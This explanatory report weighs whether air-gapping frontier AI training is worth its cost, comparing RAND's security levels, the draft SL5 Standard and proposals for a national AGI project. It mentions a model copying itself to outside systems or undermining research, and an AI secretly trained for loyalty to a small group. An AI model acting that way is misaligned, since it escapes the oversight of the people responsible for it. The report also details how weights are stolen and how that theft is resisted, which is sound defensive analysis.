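# Air-gapping frontier AI training: whether it is worth the cost and which threats it leaves open

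## What disconnecting frontier training means, and the argument for it

Air-gapping frontier AI training means training the most capable AI models on computers with no network link to the outside world. The main aim is to stop foreign intelligence services from copying a model over the internet. Governments have long kept their most secret systems on separate networks, but commercial AI developers generally keep their data centers connected to offices, cloud providers and customers.

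Several security documents now propose some form of isolation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organization RAND urged developers to begin setting up completely isolated networks for training and research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft requirements for such a network, written on behalf of a task force that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST mentions "sometimes physical air-gapping" among the protections for AI data centers. NIST's stated purpose there is to keep training data untainted and legally compliant, not to prevent theft.

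### Weights, checkpoints and the value of a copy

In storage, a large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what the model can do. Training sets these numbers by running a batch of text or practice tasks through the model, scoring the output, calculating how a small change in each weight would have improved the score, and adjusting all the weights slightly in that direction. This cycle repeats a huge number of times across thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. Since a hardware fault could otherwise destroy weeks of work, the software also saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. A late checkpoint may be nearly as good as the finished model, so a thief need not wait for the training run to end. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, recommends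 treating the places that store checkpoints as high-privilege systems.

Running a finished model, called inference, leaves the weights unchanged. The chips combine a user's text with the weights to produce new text. One running copy needs far fewer chips than training did, and a company usually runs many copies for customers who reach them over the internet. A public service therefore needs a connection, but training can in principle run without one once the data and software are inside the building. Disconnecting training deals directly with only the first of the five settings in which RAND says a developer has to protect weights: training, research on trained models, the developer's own internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at another organization's site.

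A copy of the weights is worth stealing because it contains the result of all the expensive inputs to training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids that expense and pays only for the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

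The developer also loses control over how the model is used. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, notes that people who hold a model's weights can run it on their own or rented computers, where monitoring for misuse is harder. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, added that thieves can remove the safety training the developer added before release. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and by early 2024 RAND had counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

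This section and later ones use an invented model with 2 trillion parameters as an example. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, its weights take up 4 terabytes. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits shrinks them to 1 terabyte, and RAND advises defenders to plan for theft of this smaller version because 4-bit models still perform decently. RAND would go further and treat the effective size as at most a tenth of the size in memory, because part of a model may be dangerous by itself and thieves may find other ways to reduce how much they must copy. For this model, that means 400 gigabytes or less. A 10-gigabit-per-second line, which is common in data centers, carries 1 terabyte in a little over 13 minutes, and a pocket-sized portable drive can hold the full 4 terabytes.

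### What counts as an air gap

The official glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for sensitive US government networks, gives two conditions for an air gap between two systems: they have no physical connection, and data crosses between them "only manually, under human control" (CNSS, 2015). Read literally, the first condition might not cover radio links. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, replied to a proposal to fix this by adding the words "or wirelessly", on a mailing list of the industry body that sets rules for website certificates. For protecting weights, a wireless link has to count as a connection.

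An air gap is by definition between two systems, so calling a system "air-gapped" is incomplete without saying what it is separated from. Much of the loose usage comes from leaving that out. For example, a closed network connects several sites through encrypted private links but has no link to the internet. People often call the whole network air-gapped, even though there is no air gap between its sites.

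NIST's glossary entry *Data Diode* defines a one-way link as a device that allows data to travel in only one direction, and NIST's *unidirectional gateway* specifies hardware that is physically unable to send anything back to the source network. A diode that points inward could feed training data into a sealed building and give a thief no return path. But it is still a physical, automatic connection, and malicious code can come in with the data. A diode that points outward, for example to export system logs, could carry stolen weights just as easily.

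A firewalled cloud is not air-gapped. Firewalls, gateways and encrypted tunnels control which traffic passes, and a software flaw or a badly written rule can let an attacker through. Vendors nonetheless stretch the term "air gap" to cover such systems. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists "logical" and "cloud" air gaps alongside physical ones, but acknowledges that the physical kind is more secure.

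The strict definition is harder to apply when a developer trains one model in two buildings joined by private fiber that carries only encrypted traffic. The buildings are not air-gapped from each other, because data flows between them automatically over a cable. If the fiber touches no outside equipment, the pair is arguably air-gapped from everyone else, but its boundary now includes every kilometer of fiber that a spy could dig up. If the traffic passes through a telephone company's routers, the pair is not air-gapped, and only encryption keeps outsiders out. "Closed network" is the safer term in both cases.

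Thiergart and colleagues use the looser definition. Their SL5 Network is "air-gapped from external networks" yet may span distant offices and data centers over encrypted links. The difference matters because they list as an open question whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker, even with several encryption devices in series.

A sealed hall that receives its training data on disks meets the definition of an air gap, which allows people to carry data across by hand. Each transfer must be a deliberate human act, but transfers still happen. Disks can bring in malicious code, and RAND includes "digital access to air-gapped networks" among its 38 methods of attack. Data also has to leave the hall if anyone outside is to use the model.

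The hardest case to classify is a sealed hall that answers queries over a very slow line. It has a cable and replies automatically, so it is not air-gapped, but the slow line may prevent bulk theft almost as well as having no line would. RAND gives the example of a server whose output cannot exceed 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out the 1-terabyte version of the example model would take about 285 years.

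Thiergart and colleagues apply the same idea in a Weight Enclave, a sealed part of the isolated network, inside one building, that holds the weights and has a hardware limit on outbound traffic. They describe these enclaves as air-gapped too, but "partial isolation" is more accurate. An outbound cap does little to protect something as small as a password or a few lines of valuable research code, and the connection still lets an attacker send instructions in.

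### RAND's scales for attackers and defenses

The protection needed depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attacks of the same-numbered grade. The table condenses the definitions of the attack grades, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces in full.

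| Attacker grade | Typical operation | Rough equivalent | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic efforts by professional hackers | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates; also insiders, who have less money but more access | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
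| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Each grade describes an operation, so the same country can run operations at different grades. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it reserves OC5 for operations against the few targets they care about most. An OC5 team has expertise years ahead of public knowledge and can draw on infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades.

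RAND is also less confident about SL5 than about the lower levels. It says that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers each level is meant to stop (or most of them, at SL2 and SL4), but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3.

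### The argument in seven premises

The case for disconnecting frontier training depends on the following premises. Each gets its own test in the sections below.

1. Capable states will try to steal frontier weights, and success would do great harm.
2. A connected system cannot keep them out.
3. Disconnection closes the remote route.
4. The routes left open are harder for the attacker, or the developer can close them by other means.
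5. Copies that people need outside the boundary do not undo the gain.
6. Nothing cheaper achieves most of the same protection.
7. The gain exceeds the cost at the time of adoption.

Thiergart and colleagues support premise 1, the motive for theft, by pointing to models that can automate AI research. Such a model could speed up work on its own successors, which gives rival states a strong reason to acquire it or to stop others from having it. The premise also assumes that the weights are the thing to guard, even though a rival might learn the methods behind them by talking to an engineer.

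The claim that a connected system cannot keep such attackers out (premise 2) comes most directly from RAND, which wrote in 2024 that protecting internet-facing models against the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible". Elsewhere in the same work, RAND says only that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice cannot do it, which leaves room for purpose-built defenses. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought no system would ever be much of an obstacle to an OC5 operation. Both views count against the argument, because isolation is unnecessary if SL3 measures are enough, and an air gap would not help much if no system is much of an obstacle to an OC5 team.

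Premise 3, that disconnection closes the remote route, is nearly true by definition, provided that the gap is real and nobody has quietly added a link for convenience. The premise does not cover bribed employees, tampered chips or break-ins, all of which are on RAND's list of attack methods. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not compensate for weakness against another. A determined state that loses the remote route can switch to one of the others, so the value of the air gap depends on how much harder, slower or riskier those are (premise 4).

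RAND's strictest security level, SL5, only partly addresses the problem of copies outside the boundary (premise 5). It keeps the weights on a completely isolated network "except for production use". If a developer trains the example model in a sealed hall and then loads the same 4 terabytes of weights onto connected servers for its customers, a thief can steal them from those servers instead. A rival with customer access can also train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Isolation during training would then mainly protect the model before its release and any models the developer never releases.

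The last two premises concern whether isolation is worth the money and delay. Someone can accept that an air gap would stop remote theft and still reject it because a connection with a capped data rate, or chips that keep the weights encrypted, would stop nearly as much for less money and delay (premise 6). Premise 7 compares gain and cost at the time of adoption because both change. A model that adds little to what rivals already have justifies less protection than one that can do most of an AI company's research, and a sealed facility takes years to build. For this reason, the SL5 Task Force separates the decision to build from the decision to activate. It wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of choosing to.

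## What the strictest weight-security frameworks require

Two documents describe in detail how a developer would isolate frontier weights. The 2024 RAND benchmark lists measures for each of RAND's five security levels. The SL5 Standard, a 2026 draft, is named after the top level and is designed to stop the same attacker. Both call for an isolated network, but RAND's is mainly a place that people have to enter in person, while the standard's can span several cities.

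### How isolation tightens from SL3 to SL5

RAND's levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL5 also has to meet every requirement from SL1 to SL4. The first two levels consist mostly of good ordinary practice, such as encrypted storage and hardware login keys. Isolation first comes up at SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, and there it is optional. The basic rule at SL3 is that nobody may read the weights directly, including authorized staff, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND offers three ways to work under that rule:

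- Staff use only functions that the security team has reviewed and found hard to abuse. A function that returns one weight at a time would fail the review, since an engineer could call it repeatedly until they had the whole model.
- Researchers run any code they like on a server that limits total output, for example to less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year.
- Engineers work in an isolated room. Its computers have no outside network link, their USB and Bluetooth connections are off, and security staff keep electronic storage from entering or leaving. Inside, people can run any code and view unlimited output, since they can take away only what they remember or write down.

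RAND calls the isolated room promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but also more expensive and harder to scale. RAND would let at most 50 people use such a room, 100 use the capped server, and 20 copy the weights. SL3 would disrupt research even at a company that never built the room, because many existing workflows break the rule by giving users full access to the weights. These include popular software for debugging and for interpretability (the study of how a model works internally).

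At SL4, the level meant to withstand standard operations by leading state services, the developer may keep weights only in protected setups that are physically separate from everything else. A setup can be a single server or a whole data center, in which case it must also be separate from the company's own offices. Setups can still have outside connections, but hardware such as low-bandwidth cables must limit the total data that leaves through them. RAND suggests a yearly limit of 5 percent of the weights' size, but says the right figure needs more research.

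The example model has 2 trillion parameters and compresses to 1 terabyte, so a limit of 5 percent a year is 50 gigabytes. That averages about 1.6 kilobytes, or roughly 400 tokens of text, per second. A research team could probably work within this limit, but a popular public service running from one such setup could not.

Other SL4 measures support the cap. Every connection passes through specialized hardware that is too simple to run arbitrary code. Staff may not bring phones or laptops near the setup, and they remove or disable the cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts in the machines inside. To test the isolation continuously, the developer also runs software in the setup that keeps trying to copy itself to the internet. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet these conditions.

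SL5 replaces the capped connection with a completely isolated network, at least for training and for research that needs direct access to the weights. Taking data out should be rare, and several people must review and approve each transfer. The data leaves encrypted, on small media that are easy to destroy and can each hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month across all routes.

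The monthly SL5 limit adds up to 600 gigabytes a year, which is 12 times what the SL4 cap would allow for the example model and more than the 400 gigabytes that RAND's advice on compression suggests a thief might need. The SL5 limit is stricter than the SL4 cap only for models larger than 12 terabytes. For smaller models, most of the protection at SL5 has to come from the people who check each transfer.

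SL5 also sets requirements beyond the network. RAND asks for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, which officials may handle only in specially built rooms called SCIFs. A developer would not need government accreditation, but it would need armed guards around the clock, and nobody could work on the system alone. Staff would inspect the equipment often, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, hidden devices and swapped cables. If a critical service failed, engineers could not plug in an outside device to repair it.

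RAND also calls for eight independent security layers at SL5, up from two at SL3 and four at SL4. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even after all the others had failed completely. RAND calls for so many because the strongest attackers keep finding flaws that nobody else knows about. It does not specify the eight layers, but an air gap could hardly supply more than one or two, so a company that disconnected its training cluster and changed little else would still be far from SL5.

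### The exception for production

RAND exempts production use from its strictest isolation, and this includes the developer's own internal use as well as public access and installation at other organizations. RAND expects every production copy of the weights to run inside a tamper-proof hardware module that can answer queries but cannot output the weights, though it knew of no existing module of this kind. The benchmark also permits outside connections to the "completely isolated" network where production critically depends on them.

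In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that developers would probably need help from the national security community. RAND was judging the SL5 measures as a whole. It says it left out measures that would require novel research or whose feasibility is unknown, and governments already run isolated networks for their own secrets. A developer could therefore probably have isolated its training in 2024, at some expense, but could not have protected its deployed models to the same standard.

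### How RAND made the benchmark, and where its experts split

The benchmark records expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people (31 according to its report's conclusion). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government security specialists, six came from the wider security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organizations, and two specialized in insider threats.

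The team first listed 38 methods of attack. It kept a method if it found a real case, if several experts vouched for cases that were not public, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought the method was new but likely to work. Experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each grade of attacker. They commented on successive drafts of the ratings and debated them at in-person workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND describes the final scores as a rough "center of mass" of opinion.

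The scores helped determine which security level each defense belonged to. A defense against an attack method went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weakest grades of attacker and higher for OC4 or OC5, so the defenses against them appear only at SL4 and SL5. RAND then revised the lists in further rounds with the experts, looking for compromises where they disagreed. No system built to the SL5 list existed, so nobody could test the list by attacking one.

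RAND also warns that public evidence understates what states can do, since most of their advanced operations never become public. This is plausible, and several interviewees with national security backgrounds said the same about operations they knew of. The case for the most expensive measures therefore depends partly on testimony that outsiders cannot check.

Experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they disagreed over details, with some wanting slightly more and others slightly less. They disagreed about what could work at all only at SL4 and SL5, where views ranged from thinking SL3 measures were enough to thinking nothing would be.

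Experts disagreed about several measures that bear directly on isolation. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called this reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful with little disruption to legitimate work and others considered both ineffective and very disruptive. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were generally those that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture, all of which isolation also harms.

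The experts agreed more readily on which measures to include than on which mattered most. They agreed overwhelmingly on only two priorities: solid basic security infrastructure, and confidential computing, which keeps data protected inside the chip during processing. Isolation was not one of them, so RAND's work supports the claim that isolation belongs in any serious defense against OC5, but it is weak evidence that isolation provides most of the benefit.

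Expert ratings varied little for ordinary hacking but a great deal for physical intrusion, supply chains, human agents and unusual ways into a network. An air gap mainly blocks ordinary hacking over the internet and leaves many of the disputed routes open. Experts therefore agree least on the argument's fourth premise, that these remaining routes are harder for the attacker or that the developer can close them.

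### The SL5 Standard: a sealed network with enclaves inside

The SL5 Standard assumes an OC5 attacker but protects more than RAND's benchmark, which covers only theft of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also cover research and software that could help a rival build a similar model, data that an attacker could poison before it reaches the model, and outputs that a rival could use to imitate it. They want to prevent sabotage and outages as well as theft. They also class the model itself as a form of insider threat, because it might try to undermine research or copy itself to outside systems, but the current draft has no measures specific to this threat.

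They chose this design for an AI company close to fully automating its own research. They argue that such a company's best models become more valuable for internal research than for serving customers. The company can then keep those models on a network that the public cannot access.

The network has two parts. Most staff would work in the outer part, the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network. All of its equipment and terminals sit in what the draft calls Red Zones, rooms built to an applicable subset of the US government's SCIF rules. These rooms have soundproofed walls and radio shielding, no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. The Weight Enclaves, the single-building areas with capped outbound traffic that hold the most capable models, are inside the SL5 Network.

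Any work that needs direct access to the weights happens in an enclave, including training, fine-tuning, running the model and interpretability research. The machines there run only programs that the company has tested, approved and cryptographically signed. Researchers commonly write and run code interactively when they explore a model, but nobody may do this in an enclave.

Most other work happens in the wider network, where rules on code are looser. Researchers can build prototypes there, and weaker models can run there. Experiments designed by a top model also run there, on confined machines with few privileges, so that untested AI-written code never executes next to the weights.

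Suppose a researcher in a San Francisco office wants to fine-tune the example model, which is in an enclave in another state. She writes the code at a terminal in a Red Zone. Once tested and signed, the code travels over an encrypted link to the data center and into the enclave. The AI chips check the signature before running the code. She gets back test scores and short summaries, because the full output might use too much of the outbound cap. If the company wants to move the tuned model to another enclave and the file exceeds the cap, staff have to carry it there on encrypted media.

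New data from outside takes a slower route through a physically separate staging area, where automated tools look for hidden attacks, such as training examples designed to corrupt a model. People review what the tools flag, or at least a sample. Thiergart and colleagues concede that current detection methods would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

The draft gives no figure for the enclaves' outbound cap, and says only that the cap should make theft infeasible within an acceptable time. It also leaves open whether an enclave needs its own building, room or just a rack. The cap also depends on the model being much larger than the useful output that has to cross the boundary. If a small model became dangerous enough to need this protection, the company would have to find another control.

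### Two meanings of isolation

At SL5, RAND wants all work on the isolated network to happen "locally and in person", except for critical production uses, so the researcher in San Francisco would have to travel to the data center. Under the SL5 Standard, she can work from her own office, because the "air-gapped" network includes that office and the encrypted line to it. The table compares the two documents and includes SL4, which the Weight Enclaves resemble in some ways.

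| | RAND, SL4 | RAND, SL5 | SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is isolated | Each setup that holds weights, from one server to a whole data center, with capped connections | The training network and at least part of the research network, with work done on site | A private network across several sites, with one-building Weight Enclaves inside it |
| What may leave | For example, 5 percent of the weights' size per year | At most 50 gigabytes a month, after review by several people | No network traffic to the outside; from an enclave, a capped flow (no figure yet) and encrypted media |
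| Who may enter | No one or two people without further approval | Nobody alone; SL3's limit of 50 people still applies | At least two people at a time; an escort for anyone below the top vetting tier |
| Models that serve the public | Stay in protected setups behind capped connections | Run in tamper-proof modules, which RAND had never seen built | Have no place on the network |

The long-distance links are the main weakness of the standard's version. Traffic must pass through two encryption devices at each end, made by different manufacturers so that a flaw in one product does not expose it. An attacker who still got through would reach the wider network, including its research code and experiment results, and could perhaps query the models. The cap on the enclave would still be an obstacle to copying the weights in bulk. The enclave boundary is therefore closer to RAND's SL4 than to its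 SL5, although the surrounding buildings and staff must meet stricter requirements than at SL4. A company that cares mostly about its weights might accept this risk so that its researchers can work from more than one place, but a company equally worried about its methods has less reason to accept it.

The standard is stricter than RAND about what code can run next to the weights. RAND's isolated room exists so that engineers can run any code they like, but the standard bans this in its enclave. Its entry rules could also be more restrictive than they first appear. Every terminal is in a Red Zone, where only people in the top vetting tier may go without an escort, and the draft describes that tier as being for custodians of the weights. Taken literally, these rules would require the company to put most of its researchers through its most intensive vetting or have them escorted all day.

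Because the standard sets public-facing models aside, it offers little guidance to a company that trains a model in isolation and then releases it.

### Where the frameworks stood in late 2026

The latest public version of the SL5 Standard appears to be version 0.1, which Thiergart and colleagues updated on June 4, 2026. It has 43 controls in ten groups, and its *Security Architecture Overview* describes the network and the enclaves as the March draft did. This version covers only measures with long lead times, such as buildings, chips and staff. A complete standard would add most of the controls that governments already use for secret systems.

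According to the SL5 Task Force's project description, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5 and will probably still fall short when AI research becomes automated. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, reports that the task force is now building prototypes of mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers. These prototypes may provide the first practical evidence on whether researchers can work under SL5 rules.

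The standard consists of additions to NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalog of security controls for US federal systems. The Foundation for American Innovation recommended the same approach in February 2026, after finding that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. One reason it gave was that training chips exchange so much data that ordinary network monitoring tools may not keep up, which also supports setting hard limits at the boundary.

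The US government's own guidance is at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published in July 2026, compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers and makes basic recommendations that private companies may choose to follow. It covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to a related project. Its model data center has four zones, one of which connects the facility to outside networks, so the draft treats a connection as normal. It mentions occasional air-gapping but does not make it a general requirement.

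The NIST draft does share one concern with the SL5 Standard. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* reports that the draft warns that attackers could intercept traffic between data centers that train a model together over public high-speed networks. It also says that earlier NIST publications became binding on federal contractors and that this one could too. For now, RAND's benchmark, the SL5 Standard and the NIST draft are voluntary for private developers.

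## Proposals for isolated training inside a national AI project

Voluntary standards leave each company to decide whether to isolate its training. Some writers want the US government to help isolate training, or to run the most advanced training itself. They often argue that frontier training should be isolated, that only the government can isolate it well enough, and that it should therefore happen in a national project. The main proposals all favor some isolation but differ on how much the government should own.

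### What the proposals ask for

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most sweeping demand. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he called for "fully airgapped datacenters" with security on par with military bases. All researchers would work in SCIFs under constant monitoring. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body would keep attacking the system to find its weaknesses.

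He wants the same protection for the servers that run finished models, which RAND's SL5 exempts. He expects developers to have far more chips for running models than for training them, and to use those chips for automated AI research as soon as models can do it. A public service needs an outside connection, so his proposal only suits models that the project keeps for its own use.

Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can automate AI research, which he thinks would erase the US lead over China. He also wants developers to build and test such a model in an air-gapped cluster in case they cannot control it. But he considers it more urgent to protect research methods than weights, and an air gap around the weights does much less to protect the methods. He says he cannot properly specify the security needed and refers readers to RAND.

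*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, calls for a new data center with SL5 protection, including a completely isolated network for the weights. The Harrises spent a year investigating how a government-backed project could work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They doubt that developers can retrofit existing sites, and they would move research offices away from cities, where spies can easily hide listening equipment. Intelligence specialists told them that even private fiber between distant campuses would be too vulnerable, which would confine training to one region.

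Harris and Harris wrote after a US congressional commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They set aside whether the government should nationalize the AI companies, hire them as contractors or offer them incentives, and focus on problems that any of these arrangements would have to solve. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and they redacted many details, so outsiders cannot check some of their strongest claims, including the claim that foreign spies have "almost certainly" penetrated every leading US AI company.

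The most gradual plan comes from Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, in an essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes three steps toward a secure data center:

- Government agencies study whether an SL5 data center is feasible and whether they could convert an existing one.
- The Defense or Energy Department sponsors small pilot sites that run models but do not pretrain them (pretraining is the long first stage of training). These sites test equipment, train staff and serve government users. They can also take in a model if its developer discovers only after training that it needs this much protection.
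- The government and industry build full-scale facilities for tens of billions of dollars. The government owns them, and public-private partnerships operate them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories.

Nevo mentions an air gap only as one way to give staff flexible access to sensitive material, an arrangement similar to RAND's isolated room. He wants the country to have the option of SL5 without committing in advance to use it. Government agencies could adopt the tools after receiving a model from a company, or companies could adopt them directly. The pilot sites would protect a finished model from later theft, but they would not help if a spy had already copied a late checkpoint from the connected site where the company trained the model.

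### Whether isolation needs the government

A company does not need the government's help to build a data center without an outside connection, so the claim that only the government can isolate training is about the other ways someone could get the weights. Aschenbrenner argues that private companies lack the NSA's knowledge of how states attack, the authority to vet employees intensively, and the power to threaten leakers with prison.

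His most direct evidence is an estimate from an unnamed security expert. The expert thought that even after an all-out private security effort, China could probably still steal AGI weights if it made doing so its top priority. Getting the odds down to single digits, the expert said, would require "more or less, a government project". The number deserves little weight because it has no name or method behind it. The claim that government involvement is needed is more credible, since RAND also thought SL5 would probably take government help.

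Government control does not guarantee good security. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the government's record is imperfect, and his list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government and the infiltration of an air-gapped atomic weapons program.

Nevo argues that government should be involved because companies have too little incentive to secure their models. A company bears only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in its model for use in wartime, for example, the company loses nothing in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that do not. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a 10 percent slowdown could hurt one company, but that the country would be better off progressing at 90 percent of the pace and keeping its advantage than losing the whole advantage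 to theft. This assumes that theft is nearly certain without the security measures and that the measures would stop it. Even if both assumptions hold, the argument supports subsidies or rules for every company at least as well as it supports public ownership.

The government can also lend its expertise without taking over. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told defense, energy and intelligence officials to form security partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, running practice attacks, helping to vet staff and strengthening data centers. Companies could also receive the kind of technical support that defense contractors get. Some of the design work is already happening outside government, since Thiergart described the SL5 Task Force as a cross-industry group of about 40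 people.

Vetting staff is harder to leave to companies. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading US AI companies were born abroad. Harris and Harris suggest expanding a program that lets US national laboratories hire foreign specialists, and issuing an executive order that allows AI companies to hire and dismiss people based on government-certified background checks. Nevo thinks employment law may need exceptions and cites nuclear regulation as a precedent. These measures would need government authority, but private employers could apply them.

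The available evidence therefore supports government help with an isolated site much more strongly than government ownership. Nobody has yet shown that a private company can reach SL5 even with that help, so proponents of a government project could still be right.

### Whether government help means a single project

A government could secure several competing projects. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note from the research nonprofit Forethought, examines this possibility. Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money for each. But it would also be a more attractive target, and attacks might start before its defenses were ready. If it grew very large, it might not be easier to defend, since every extra employee and building gives spies another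 way in.

Forethought concludes that the net effect of centralization on weight theft is unclear. It is more confident that centralization would keep weights from weaker states and criminals than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

The best security argument for a single project is that, with several, a thief needs to break into only one. Suppose, for illustration, that three projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing their weights. The chance that at least one loses them is about 27 percent, so a single project would be safer if its own risk stayed below that. It might not, because attackers could concentrate on it. The advantage also shrinks if all three projects use the same chips and software, because shared weaknesses would bring their combined risk below 27 percent. Whether a single project is safer depends on how much harder attackers would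 try to break into it, which nobody has measured.

Forethought admits that its authors are not security experts, and that perhaps only a centralized project could be secure enough. Nevo's plan suggests a compromise. Rival companies could train their models in separate halls of government-owned facilities, which would give them the same protection while they remained separate companies with separate leaders. They would still share some risks, such as a corrupt guard.

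Aschenbrenner's main historical example also gives little support to centralization. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had made a faulty measurement, could not check it against Fermi's, and chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner believes this choice doomed the German bomb effort. If so, the example shows how valuable a secret can be, but Szilard and Fermi kept this one before the Manhattan Project existed.

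### Concentrated power and secrecy

Forethought thinks centralizing AGI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it calls this view very uncertain. With no competing project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models. A small group could keep the strongest AI for itself, or secretly train it to be loyal to the group, and use it to seize power.

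Isolation adds to this danger even if the project stays private, because fewer people can use or inspect the model. Harris and Harris write that security requires keeping the controlling group small, and that a few people, or even one, could end up directing a company's most advanced work.

One proposal is to set up oversight before the project needs it, borrowing from government controls on nuclear weapons. Several leaders with different responsibilities would approve major decisions. Overseers would talk directly to researchers instead of relying on management, and whistleblowers would have explicit protection. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) contains similar ideas, including mandatory reports whenever training passes a set amount of computing power and a way for technical staff to trigger an emergency pause.

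Such rules would help, but Forethought doubts that they would constrain a project that had already become extremely powerful. A single project's leaders could weaken or ignore their own rules, whereas competitors can keep putting pressure on a company whatever its leaders want. Harris and Harris concede that nobody has experience designing oversight for a project like this, and that checks can slow the work.

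Some remedies for concentrated power also conflict with isolation. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the pretraining and safety testing, then let private companies adapt and sell models close to the state of the art. It also suggests requiring a leading developer to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Both ideas are compatible with isolating the best model, but they require the project to let slightly weaker ones out. If the weaker models are still dangerous in the wrong hands, the project has to choose between sharing power and preventing theft.

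Proponents reply that theft is the greater danger. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would force the US into a reckless race. He adds that weak security would give the technology to countries such as Russia and North Korea. Forethought's paper accepts that these risks could outweigh the risk of concentrated power but doubts that they do, partly because it puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who thinks that chance is much higher has more reason to accept a central project, provided that it would be more secure.

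Another option is to share control among countries. In *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought tentatively favors a coalition of democracies that includes the US over a US-only government project, although bureaucracy and concentrated power remain worries. If the project were isolated, member countries would also have to trust one another's vetting, since a spy from any of them could work inside the isolated facility.

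### Provoking rivals

*Against Aschenbrenner* criticizes the national security framing itself, arguing that describing AI as a decisive weapon in a contest with China makes the dangerous race more likely because governments respond with extraordinary measures.

Harris and Harris reply that the race has already started. They point to Chinese spying and a planned investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, and doubt that China could push much harder. Yet elsewhere in their work they expect a US project to make China speed up and try to disrupt the project. They also say the project could not be kept secret because it would use so much energy. Their account therefore supports the worry that an announced national project would provoke a response, even if a private race would provoke some of the same behavior.

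An air gap would not stop that response if it were physical sabotage. A special forces operator told Harris and Harris that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data center, and the site's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris say cheap additions could block some versions of the attack.

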